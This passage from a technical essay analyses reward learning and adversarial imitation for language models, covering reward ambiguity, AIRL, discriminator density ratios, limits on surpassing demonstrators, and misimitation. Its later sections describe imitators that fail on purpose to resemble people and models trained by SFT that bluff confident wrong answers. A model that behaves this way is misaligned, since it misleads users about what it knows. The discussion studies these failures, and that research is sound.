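where $v$ can be any function of the situation. They explain the result by counting. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown values. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because its probabilities sum to one in each situation, so $n$ values remain free. Watching the same demonstrator under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, would determine the reward up to a constant.

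Later work has extended this result without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for continuous situations and actions, where the reward for events with zero probability under the optimal policy also cannot be inferred from behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule as a convention for selecting one of the compatible rewards, which gives statisticians a definite target to estimate.

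*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward compatible with the data gives the same result in the intended application. Shaping is therefore harmless to a developer who trains a policy in the original environment. It can mislead someone who reads the reward to learn what the demonstrators wanted, as the "Certainly" example shows, and it can cause trouble when the environment changes.

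### Separating the reward from the environment

Suppose a learned reward depends on the current situation and the action. Any shaping in it then assumes where each action leads. If the same action later leads somewhere else, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the reward may favour the wrong policy. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method, AIRL, that tries to avoid this. Their discriminator has a fixed form:

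$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The policy's probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ is known, and training adjusts only $g$ and $h$. The terms in $h$ have the same form as shaping, so they can account for it and leave $g$ to represent the reward for being in a situation. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the situation, the environment is deterministic, and its situations are sufficiently connected.

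The AIRL paper tested the method by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a simulated maze, the demonstrations went around one side of a wall, and the test maze required going around the other. Only AIRL with a reward that depended solely on the situation reached the goal consistently. Versions whose reward also depended on the action encouraged the old, now-blocked route. In a harder test, a four-legged simulated robot had to run after losing the use of two legs. The situation-only reward was useful but fell well short of the true reward. A policy trained on it scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for one that GAIL had trained on the intact robot.

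This repair matters less for language models that write single answers, because adding a token always has the same effect. The proof also would not apply token by token. It requires a chain of links between any two situations, where two situations are linked if the same earlier situation can lead directly to both. Each partial text has only one predecessor, so a chain can connect only texts that are identical except for their last token. The problem could return for agents that use websites or software tools, because websites and tools do change.

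### Whole responses to a prompt

Most recent methods treat a complete response as a single action, which leaves much less ambiguity in the reward. There is no later situation to value, so Cao and colleagues' formula reduces to $\lambda\log\pi(y\mid x)+v(x)$, where $v(x)$ is one free number for each prompt.

Ma and colleagues prove a matching result for the discriminator itself. Theirs compares a demonstrator's response with a negative, a model response to the same prompt that it learns to score lower. Let $p_{\text{demo}}$ be the demonstrator's distribution and $q$ the distribution of the negatives. Suppose that there are finitely many possible responses, that both distributions give each of them some probability, and that the discriminator can represent any score. Its ideal score is then

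$$r^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt.

The proof considers two responses at a time. Let $d$ be the score of response $i$ minus the score of response $j$. Training meets pairs in which the demonstrator wrote $i$ and the model wrote $j$ with probability $p_i q_j$, and the reverse with probability $p_j q_i$. Together they contribute

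$$p_i q_j\log(1+e^{-d})+p_j q_i\log(1+e^{d})$$

to the loss, which is smallest when $d=\log(p_i/q_i)-\log(p_j/q_j)$. The log ratio gives every pair its best gap at once, so no other set of gaps can do better. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the gaps alone, which is why $c(x)$ remains free.

This offset is harmless in training because GRPO subtracts it. In the closed-form update under a KL penalty, the offset multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, and rescaling the probabilities removes it. The offset matters only when comparing scores across prompts. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another, so developers could not use the scores to find the prompts that a model handles worst.

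*Learning from Failures* (2025) warns that methods for recovering rewards from language models inherit the classical ambiguity. When rewards are assigned to whole responses, the part of this ambiguity due to shaping is an offset that training ignores. A more serious problem is that the log ratio does not measure what the demonstrators value, even when the discriminator estimates that ratio perfectly.

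### A score that depends on the negatives

The ratio's denominator depends on the model, so the learned reward can change while the demonstrators stay the same. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of response, A and B. The demonstrator gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current policy does the opposite. A's score is then higher than B's by $\log 16$, or about 2.77. If half of the negatives come from earlier policies that gave each kind equally often, A makes up 35% of the negatives and the gap falls to about $\log 7.4$, or 2.01. The first two rows below are their example, and the others use the same formula.

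| Source of the negatives | Share of A in the negatives | Odds of A, demonstrator relative to negatives | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.20 | 16 | 2.77 |
| Half current, half older policies | 0.35 | 7.4 | 2.01 |
| A policy that gives each equally often | 0.50 | 4 | 1.39 |
| A policy that matches the demonstrator | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| A policy that gives A too often | 0.90 | 0.44 | −0.81 |

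The last row reverses the order, although the demonstrator still gives A four times as often as B. During training, this reversal corrects a policy that favors A too strongly, but it would be wrong to read it as the demonstrator's preference.

Mixing in older negatives also moves the point at which the reward goes flat. If the policy gives A the correct 80% of the time, but half of the negatives still come from policies that gave A 50% of the time, the score still favours A by about 0.77. If the pool of older responses never changed and there were no KL penalty, the policy would end up always giving A. Ma and colleagues' pool avoids this by holding only about 16 training steps' worth of comparisons, so the older responses soon resemble the current ones.

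### What the demonstrators intended

A high score coincides with quality only when the demonstrators are better than the model in the ways they differ. Li and colleagues note that for a nontrivial share of prompts, the demonstrated response may be no better than the model's, or partly worse. The discriminator still learns to score it higher. If demonstrators make a particular factual mistake in 5% of their answers and the model makes it in 1%, the log ratio is about 1.6 for answers with the mistake and slightly below zero for answers without it.

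Even excellent demonstrators have incidental habits. Suppose doctors answer health questions correctly 90% of the time and, independently, use British spelling 90% of the time. If a model is also correct 90% of the time but uses British spelling in only 10% of its answers, an ideal discriminator gives British spelling an advantage of $\log 81$, about 4.4, and gives correctness none. If a model instead matches the doctors' spelling but is correct only half the time, the discriminator gives correctness an advantage of $\log 9$, about 2.2, and gives spelling none. The doctors are the same in both cases, but the first reward seems to show that they care only about spelling, and the second that they care only about being correct.

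Removing the model from the comparison would not solve this. Under Cao and colleagues' assumption, the doctors' own probabilities imply equal rewards for correctness and British spelling, because both occur equally often. Under the formula, every regularity in the demonstrator's choices counts as something the demonstrator wants. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because they would only give more precise estimates of the same frequencies.

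Developers therefore have to supply the missing information in some other way. Wiliński and colleagues do so by choosing which features the discriminator can use, since a discriminator that never receives the spelling cannot reward it. They report that Sun and van der Schaar trained a discriminator to separate an SFT model's outputs from those of the model before SFT, partly so that it would not simply detect who wrote the text. Such a discriminator rewards whatever SFT changed, which would include British spelling if the SFT model had picked it up. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead assumes a stated bound on how far each imperfect demonstrator falls short of the best policy. To set such a bound for human answers to open-ended questions, someone would first have to judge the answers.

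### The flat reward at a match

When the policy matches the demonstrators exactly, the ratio is 1 for every response, so every response gets the same reward. Fu and colleagues called GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. Wiliński and colleagues also list it as a limitation of their method, noting that the signal weakens "by construction" as the policy approaches the demonstrations.

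A constant score is weak evidence that the policy matches the demonstrations when the discriminator receives only a few features. Wiliński and colleagues show that a constant score is optimal for their own discriminator whenever the averages of its eight features, their squares and their pairwise products are the same in the demonstrations and the policy's responses.

AIRL's discriminator avoids the flat reward because it handles the policy's probability separately. When the policy exactly matches the demonstrator, $D$ is one half everywhere, but $f$ still equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability for each action. A language-model version could add the policy's log-probability back to the discriminator's score, which would leave $\log p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)$ plus the offset. But at a match this would give little new information, because the policy's log-probabilities would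 already contain it.

The logarithm of the demonstrator's probability also gives lower scores to answers that can be worded in many ways, a defect that the ratio partly corrects. Suppose that 10% of people answer a question with "Yes." and 90% give a full explanation, spread evenly over 10,000 wordings. Each explanation has a probability of 0.00009, so "Yes." scores about 7 points higher than any of them, even though most people preferred to explain. Dividing by the model's probabilities cancels this effect if the model spreads its explanations over the same wordings in the same way, but it also makes the score depend on that model.

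### Reusing a finished discriminator

Suppose developers freeze a discriminator from the two-response example and use it to train a second model, which initially gives A half the time. With a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the second model's initial policy, training multiplies its odds of giving A by the figure in the table's third column. The discriminator from the start of the first model's training raises the second model's probability of giving A to 94%, above the demonstrator's 80%. The discriminator from the end, when the first model had matched the demonstrator, leaves it at 50%. Only a discriminator trained against a policy that also gave A half the time brings it to exactly 80%.

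In practice, training stops before the policy matches its demonstrators exactly, so the discriminator does not end up perfectly flat. The theory predicts that the remaining score will consist of the differences the policy failed to remove and estimation error. The better the policy has copied a quality, the less that quality counts, which makes a final discriminator especially misleading as a statement of human values. If the policy has become as honest as its demonstrators, the discriminator gives honesty no weight, but it might give a great deal to a leftover punctuation habit.

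A new model may also write responses that neither the demonstrators nor the first policy had produced by the end of training. Ma and colleagues' theorem covers these responses only because it assumes unlimited data and a positive probability for every response. In practice the discriminator has few or no examples of them, so its scores for them depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

A reward that works for the policy it was learned with can fail to train a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from preference comparisons, froze them, and used them to train new policies from random starting weights. On a simulated running robot, the longer the original policy trained between rounds of data collection, the better it became and the worse the new policies did. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons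 had become concentrated on good behaviour, so the reward guided untrained policies poorly. In a small grid world, individual reward networks sometimes gave falsely high scores to places that the data barely covered. Averaging five networks removed the failures there.

Adversarial training is similar in one respect, because the discriminator also stops receiving examples of bad responses as the policy improves. But McKinney and colleagues used preference data rather than a discriminator, and a pretrained language model starts much closer to sensible behaviour than a randomly initialised robot. Their results make it plausible that a learned reward would fail when reused with language models, but they don't indicate how common such failures would be.

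Other learned rewards have worked when reused to train new policies. McKinney and colleagues cite a method by Ni and colleagues that learned rewards from demonstrations and produced retrained policies as good as the expert. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that policies retrained on repaired rewards were near-optimal in all three simulated tasks, although performance in one task deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. However, success in one setting doesn't show that a reward is correct. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward whose values differed substantially from the true ones. It still trained good policies in two grid worlds but would have failed completely in another.

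The most relevant counter-evidence comes from language models. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from demonstrations alone and reports that it judged response quality well on held-out preference data and a public benchmark for reward models. This is compatible with the theory, because the reward does not compare the demonstrations with a changing policy. The reward is chosen so that its best policy, under a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. With unlimited data and flexible models, the solution is the log ratio of a response's probability under the demonstrators to its probability under the reference model, plus an offset for each prompt. This reward does not become constant as the policy improves, and it should often favour better responses where the demonstrators are better than the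 reference model.

A discriminator trained against a fixed and reasonably varied set of model responses should therefore transfer better than the final discriminator from a successful adversarial run. It would still reward the demonstrators' habits along with their intentions, as the frozen discriminator of Wiliński and colleagues did with length. For training a new model by adversarial imitation, the demonstrations are more useful than the old discriminator, because developers can use them to train a new discriminator against the new model's own responses. To learn which of the demonstrators' regularities people value, developers would need other evidence, such as preference comparisons between responses that differ in only one of them.

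## What theory says about doing better than the demonstrators

A developer who only wants a good policy doesn't need to work out which reward the demonstrators had in mind, because a policy that does as well as they do under every reward they might have had also does as well under the real one. By the same argument, there is a limit to how much better than the demonstrators the policy can be.

### The ceiling

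A policy's return, $J$, is the average total reward it earns. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of rewards that a discriminator could represent, and suppose that no reward in the set separates the policy from the demonstrators by more than $\varepsilon$ on average. If the true reward $r^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, then

$$\left|J(\text{policy})-J(\text{demonstrators})\right| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{model}}}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{human}}}[r^*]\right| \le \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\left|\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{model}}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{human}}}[f]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

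Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, used this reasoning to analyse a large family of imitation methods, and they describe GAIL as solving this problem or a related one. They state the bound as a limit on how far the policy can fall below the demonstrators, but it also limits how far the policy can rise above them, because they assume that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the negative of every reward in it.

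The bound holds whichever reward in $\mathcal{F}$ is the true one, so the ambiguity of the learned reward does no harm here. But the bound also rules out improving on the demonstrators by more than $\varepsilon$. If the model is right more often than they are, a discriminator that can represent correctness will learn to treat correct answers as evidence that the model wrote them.

The bound uses the best classifier's accuracy to limit how much the policy's performance can differ from the demonstrators'. Suppose half of a set of responses come from the demonstrators and half from the policy, and no possible classifier can identify the source correctly more than 55% of the time. For any reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy's average reward can then differ from the demonstrators' by at most 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. If the demonstrators answer 70% of questions correctly, the policy must answer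 between 60% and 80% correctly.

On a task with $T$ steps, a difference of $\varepsilon$ per step can add up to a difference of $T\varepsilon$ in return. Swamy and colleagues give an example of this, in which a policy steps off a cliff at the first move with probability $\varepsilon$ and then spends the rest of the task at the bottom. Over 500 steps, an agent whose average reward per step is only 0.01 below the demonstrators' could lose 5 points of return this way. For a single answer, $T$ is 1, so the difference does not accumulate.

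Li and colleagues show how quickly adversarial training of language models can approach the ceiling by bounding the error of the averaged policies. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. It applies to methods such as SPIN, which trains a model against its own earlier versions and can't improve it further once it matches its demonstrations. Like Swamy and colleagues, Li and colleagues assume that the discriminator could represent the true reward, and they acknowledge that this may not hold in practice.

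A discriminator that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones puts no pressure on the model to match its demonstrators' accuracy. A pretrained model that knew more than its demonstrators might then keep its advantage, but the discriminator would also fail to correct a model that knew less.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation methods that aim to surpass the expert add a further mechanism. The theory describes several such mechanisms, each of which uses information or an assumption that exact matching does not.

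### Knowing which direction is better

Abbeel and Ng's influential 2004 algorithm matched the demonstrator's average on a list of features, assuming that the true reward was a weighted sum of them. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, pointed out that the resulting policy does almost as well as the demonstrator but "also almost as badly". They asked what would change if the developer knew the sign of each weight but not its size, for instance that speed is good and collisions are bad.

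They define every feature so that more of it is better, and set up a game in which one player chooses a policy $\psi$ and an opponent chooses the weights $w$, which are non-negative and sum to one. Let $\mu(\psi)$ and $\mu_E$ be the feature totals of the policy and the demonstrator, with later steps discounted. The value of the game is

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\; w\cdot\left(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\right).$$

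The opponent does best to put all the weight on the feature where the policy compares worst with the demonstrator. The value $v^*$ is the largest margin by which a policy can beat the demonstrator on every feature at once. It cannot be negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value is the same if the opponent chooses first, and for any fixed weights the best policy is at least as good as the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds a policy whose return is at least the demonstrator's plus $v^*$, minus a small error. In each round it shifts weight towards the features on which the latest policy did badly, then finds the best policy for the new weights. The final policy is to pick one of the policies from these rounds at random and follow it.

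They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in a small driving simulator with two demonstrators. One drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrator | Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Abbeel and Ng (same as demonstrator) | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Syed and Schapire | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
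| Bad | Abbeel and Ng (same as demonstrator) | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Syed and Schapire | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The fast demonstrator already drove at top speed, so no policy could beat it on every feature and $v^*$ was zero. The theorem guaranteed only that the new policy would be no worse, but it had fewer than half as many collisions as the demonstrator. With the bad demonstrator, the algorithm produced a sensible driver from demonstrations of terrible driving, mainly because it was told which features were good and which were bad. Even with no demonstrations, it learned to avoid collisions and stay on the road in this simulator.

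The advantage disappears if the developer adds the negative of every feature to the list. Syed and Schapire show that $v^*$ is then always zero and the algorithm goes back to mimicry. An ordinary discriminator has the same problem, because it can learn to penalise the model for being more accurate than the demonstrators as easily as for being less accurate. A one-sided discriminator for language models might be constrained so that an answer's score can rise, but never fall, as its sources support a larger share of its claims. Few properties of text are so reliably good or bad. If a developer marked length as good, for example, the discriminator could no longer discourage padding. Ranking-based methods such as D-REX try to learn the direction from the data, by comparing behaviour with deliberately worsened versions of it.

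### Pooling imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrations for language models usually come from many people, who make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when a model trained on such a mixture can outperform every person who contributed to it.

In their basic setting, an expert chosen uniformly at random answers each question, so a perfect copy gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected reward is then the average of the experts' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. Zhang and colleagues note that the assumption about who answers matters. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's, and a test covers both fields equally. Each scores 55%, and so does a perfect copy of data in which they answered questions at random. If each had answered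 only questions in their own field, a perfect copy would score 90%. This is consistent with the bound, because the demonstrator in the bound is whatever process wrote the data, and here that process does better than either person.

Zhang and colleagues' main result concerns temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours likely outputs when it generates text. At a temperature of 1, the model samples each output with the probability it predicts, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. They proved that a model outperforms the best expert at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always picking the most likely output. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the demonstrators. This removes scattered errors, as when a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes responds at random, or when several experts are each right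 in one area and guess elsewhere.

They tested the idea by training transformers with 50 million parameters to predict moves in human chess games from Lichess. Each model trained only on games by players rated below a cap. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves less for voting to correct, and they found less variety under the higher caps. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because they used only three caps and measured variety only in positions that many games had in common. Lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of the gain came from a minority of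 positions, as one would expect if voting mainly removes occasional blunders.

The improvement was large, but Zhang and colleagues caution that it consists of removing errors and is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill denoising and distinguish it from skill selection (the doctor and the lawyer are a simple case) and skill generalization. Using simulated experts with different knowledge, they too found that diverse training data helps a model outperform its sources.

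### A hundred questions

Voting helps only when the most common answer is right. Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 80 easy ones, 80% of demonstrators give the right answer. On 20 hard ones, only 30% do, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. The middle row of the table shows the result of moderate sharpening, in which the human frequencies are squared and rescaled. This calculation assumes that the demonstrators who miss an easy question also all give the same wrong answer.

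| How the policy answers | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As often as people do | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Squared frequencies | 94% | 16% | 78% |
| Always the commonest answer | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Always giving the most common answer raises accuracy by 20 points on easy questions and lowers it by 30 on hard ones, so it improves the overall score only when fewer than 40% of the questions are hard. Someone who looked only at the overall score would see it rise from 70% to 80% and might miss that the policy now gets every hard question wrong.

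The loss matters more if a verifier is available. On a hard question, a policy that copies the human frequencies gives at least one right answer in ten attempts 97% of the time, and a verifier could pick it out. If the policy always gives the shared error instead, there is no right answer to pick. If developers then used that policy's answers to train another model, an error made by 70% of people would look unanimous.

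The harm from mode collapse therefore depends on the task. A model that always tells the most common story fails, since no single story is right and readers want more than one. A model that always gives the most common answer to a question may become more accurate, provided people's errors are scattered. If many people make the same error, collapse makes the model repeat it more often.

Successful adversarial imitation would undo both the benefit and the harm of always giving the most common answer. An ideal discriminator that saw one answer at a time could distinguish a policy that does this from people 61% of the time. On easy questions, it would score wrong answers higher than right ones, because only people give wrong answers to those questions. Retraining the discriminator as the policy changed would push the policy back towards 70% accuracy.

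Some kinds of collapse do not resemble a vote. A policy with one fixed answer per question, drawn at random from people's answers, would lose all its variety and still score about 70% on average. Training against a frozen discriminator can produce a lower score, because the answer with the highest density ratio need not be the most common human answer. Suppose the model starts out right on 90% of its attempts at an easy question, compared with 80% for people. Right answers then have a ratio of 0.89 and wrong ones a ratio of 2. With the log ratio as the reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the frozen discriminator gives the right answer only about 0.3% of the time. A model that starts out better than its demonstrators is therefore especially prone to this failure.

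### Adding a second reward

Developers can also stop treating the human distribution as the target. Suppose that the policy earns the log density ratio from an ideal online discriminator plus $\alpha q(x,y)$, where $q$ is an independent measure of quality and $\alpha$ is its weight. The average reward is then

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{model}}}[q]-D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{human}}),$$

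and the policy that maximises it is proportional to $p_{\text{human}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\alpha q(x,y)}$. The discriminator now does the job of a KL penalty, with people as the reference. It keeps answers close to what people might write, while $q$ determines which of those answers become more common.

In the test above, let $q$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\alpha=2$, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of about 7.4. The policy is right on 97% of easy questions and 76% of hard ones, or 93% overall. Unlike a vote, the second reward raises accuracy on the hard questions as well, because it supplies information that isn't in the human frequencies.

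The policy also inherits any mistakes in $q$. If $q$ came from a judge model that shared the popular misconception on the hard questions, the policy would be right on only about 5% of them. The gain therefore depends on how independent the second reward is of the demonstrators' errors. A verifier such as a set of unit tests is more independent than a judge model trained on human writing, but many open-ended tasks have no verifier. Where one exists, some methods give the discriminator's reward only to answers that pass it.

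Developers can instead raise the limit on an imitator's performance by improving its demonstrators. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, accepts that an imitator trained to match an expert's features never outperforms the expert and copies "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstrations. But it argues that mimicry need not stop at human level, because demonstrators can use AI systems while they work. A person who checks answers with good tools might get most of the hard questions right, and an exact imitator would then do so too. The theorem still holds, since the imitator only equals its demonstrators. Christiano suspects that such a process could make full use of AI abilities, but leaves the question open.

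### What supervised copying already achieves

SFT and exact adversarial imitation have the same target, the demonstrators' own distribution. A discriminator is therefore worth the trouble only where SFT falls short of that target. Foster and colleagues proved how far short it can fall when the class of candidate policies contains the demonstrator's. For a demonstrator who always responds to a situation in the same way,

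$$J(\text{demonstrator})-J(\text{SFT})\le 4R\,D_H^2,$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, here those of complete responses. With $n$ demonstrations, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the demonstrator's choices vary, it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so ten times as many demonstrations reduce it by a factor of about three instead of ten.

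Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no imitation algorithm can improve on these rates across all problems, even if it can question the demonstrator during training. Adversarial imitation does not question the demonstrator, so it cannot have a general advantage. It can still do better on particular problems, and Foster and colleagues expect methods related to GAIL to need fewer demonstrations in some cases. They suspect that the compounding errors people observe in language models come from the difficulty of learning the distribution well, for instance because of the architecture or the optimiser, rather than from next-token prediction itself.

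This leaves two main ways a discriminator can help. One is when the model is too small to represent its demonstrators, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Because SFT is mode-covering, such a model puts some probability on responses the demonstrators rarely give, and a discriminator can penalise those responses. This matters most when a small model copies a much larger one.

The other arises when some of the demonstrator's behaviour is hard to copy but unimportant. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first choice follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake in it is easy to correct at the second step. Learning from recorded demonstrations requires a great many examples because the learner has to reproduce the pattern. DAgger needs only a few because the learner can query the demonstrator about what to do after its own mistakes. A discriminator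 cannot answer such queries, but if it is restricted to the features that matter, the policy also does not have to copy everything else. For example, people's exact wording is much harder to match than their rate of correct answers. Swamy and colleagues' bound implies that matching the features is enough if the true reward depends only on them. The guarantee fails if the developer leaves out a feature that people care about.

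Neither advantage makes the policy better than its demonstrators. If adversarial training improves a model from 60% to 68% on a test where the demonstrators score 70%, it has recovered most of what SFT lost, but the model still scores below the demonstrators. Researchers who compare the two training methods without also scoring the demonstrators can't tell whether the model has surpassed them or only recovered some of that loss.

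## Thought experiments about imitators whose abilities differ from the human's

The bound on the gap between a policy's performance and its demonstrators' is tight only when a discriminator can barely tell the two apart. A policy that lacks one of the demonstrators' abilities may never become that hard to distinguish from them. Training still makes it as hard to distinguish as it can be, and the behaviour that achieves this may be bad. The result is misimitation, in which a policy copies mistakes, failures or surface style because these make its outputs look like the demonstrators'.

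### The robot that learns to fail

Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry*, another essay from his blog on AI control, available on Arbital, describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

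If the robot always stacks slowly, it never does anything the person does, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum of $\log 2$, or 0.69. If it fails half the time, the divergence is 0.61. If it always fails, the divergence is 0.59, the lowest the robot can reach. The robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time, even though it could stack the blocks every time by working slowly.

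An ideal discriminator would still identify the source correctly 97.5% of the time when the robot always fails. The bound then allows the robot's success rate to differ from the person's by up to 95 percentage points, and the actual difference is that large. Retraining the discriminator does not help, because failing earns a score of about 0.05 even when the robot always fails, while slow stacking, which the person never does, earns zero.

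The choice of divergence doesn't change which policy is best here, as it did in the earlier example of notes declining an invitation. When a policy can't perform some behaviours but can mix the rest freely, the best policy under every divergence discussed so far performs the rest in the same proportions as the demonstrator. SFT has the same target, so the problem also arises without a discriminator. If the person failed in 5% of trials and stacked slowly in 1%, the best mimic would succeed one time in six. For the mimic to succeed 95% of the time, a person who still failed in 5% of trials would have to stop stacking fast altogether.

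The example depends on a discriminator that scores slow stacking as completely unlike fast stacking. A real network might give slow stacking a partial score, since the two look alike apart from their speed, but training the network on the robot's slow stacks would remove that score. The example also depends on the demonstrations containing failures. Without them, the robot would have no reason to fail, but an ideal discriminator would score everything the robot can do at zero, leaving the robot with no guidance.

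### Ways to repair the example

Christiano considers having the person operate the robot by remote control, or with help from another AI system that handles basic motions. If the robot is slow because of its arm, remote control would make the demonstrations slow too, but it would not help if the arm is fast and the learned controller is clumsy. His main suggestion is to fall back on maximisation, either by inferring the person's goal and pursuing it or by maximising a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour. He calls this sensible but would like to avoid the problems that maximisation brings.

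Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes changing the demonstrations. The person must complete the task while trying to get the discriminator to attribute the work to the robot, and the robot is trained to pass for the person. In the block example, the person would learn to stack slowly. The method works only where both can do the task in the same way. If the person can move only by walking and the robot only by crawling, the method can't teach the robot to move. It also needs demonstrators who respond to the discriminator during training, so it can't use a fixed dataset of human answers.

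An easier fix is to change what counts as a match. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (2016), by an AI Alignment Forum contributor writing as jessicat, suggests scoring an imitator more heavily on the aspects of behaviour that matter. A discriminator that ignored duration would accept slow stacking, and the robot could match the person's 95% success rate. But someone has to decide in advance that speed is unimportant, which would be wrong if the task were a race.

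### Facts the demonstrators know and the model lacks

Unlike the robot, which can't stack fast, a language model can write any text, but it may be unable to match the right text to the right prompt. Suppose people answer a set of obscure factual questions correctly 89% of the time and wrongly 1%, and say "I don't know" the remaining 10%. For each question, the model can't tell which of ten equally plausible answers is right, so it can only decide how often to guess and how often to say "I don't know".

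| Who answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| SFT (forward KL) | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| Jensen–Shannon, informed discriminator | 7% | 62% | 31% |
| Reverse KL, informed discriminator | 2% | 16% | 82% |
| Any of the three divergences, uninformed discriminator | 9% | 81% | 10% |

Only the informed discriminator can recognise the right answer to each question. The table gives the policy that minimises each divergence. SFT teaches the model to sound as informed as the people it copies, so it bluffs on nine questions in ten. An informed discriminator reduces the bluffing, and reduces it greatly if the reward heavily penalises answers that people almost never give. An uninformed discriminator cannot tell the bluffing model from people, because the model gives confident answers and admits ignorance in the same proportions as they do.

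A discriminator built from the same pretrained model as the policy, like that of Chi and colleagues, starts with the same gaps in its knowledge as the policy. It can learn facts from the demonstrations, but this helps little with questions about other facts. The calculation also assumes that the model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. If it can't distinguish them, it has to express the same level of confidence on both.

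*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result behind the SFT row. An imitator with less information than its teacher learns the average of what the teacher does across situations that look the same to it. In the paper's example, an agent faces several doors. The first opens with an unknown code and always gives 1 point. One of the others gives 2 points, and each of the rest takes away 2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. With four doors, an imitator picks one of the last three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It would do better to find the code by trial and error and collect 1 point each time, but it can't learn this by copying the teacher, who never opens that door.

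Like slow stacking, the coded door is the right choice for someone with the imitator's limitations, but no demonstration shows it. For a language model, the equivalent might be looking something up or asking a follow-up question that an expert would not need to ask. Weihs and colleagues propose training the agent by imitation only in situations where it can reproduce the teacher's choice, and by ordinary reward elsewhere. That requires a reward for the task, which many open-ended questions do not have.

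### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

A guess can lead to further errors when the model has to continue from it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model itself chooses a box at random, it predicts the prize with certainty, although its real chance is one half.

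The error comes from treating the model's own action as if the expert had taken it. Let $h$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. The belief on the left below is right for an expert's action, and the one on the right is right for the model's own:

$$P(h\mid o,a)\propto P(o\mid a,h)\,P(a\mid h)\,P(h),\qquad P(h\mid o,\mathrm{do}(a))\propto P(o\mid a,h)\,P(h).$$

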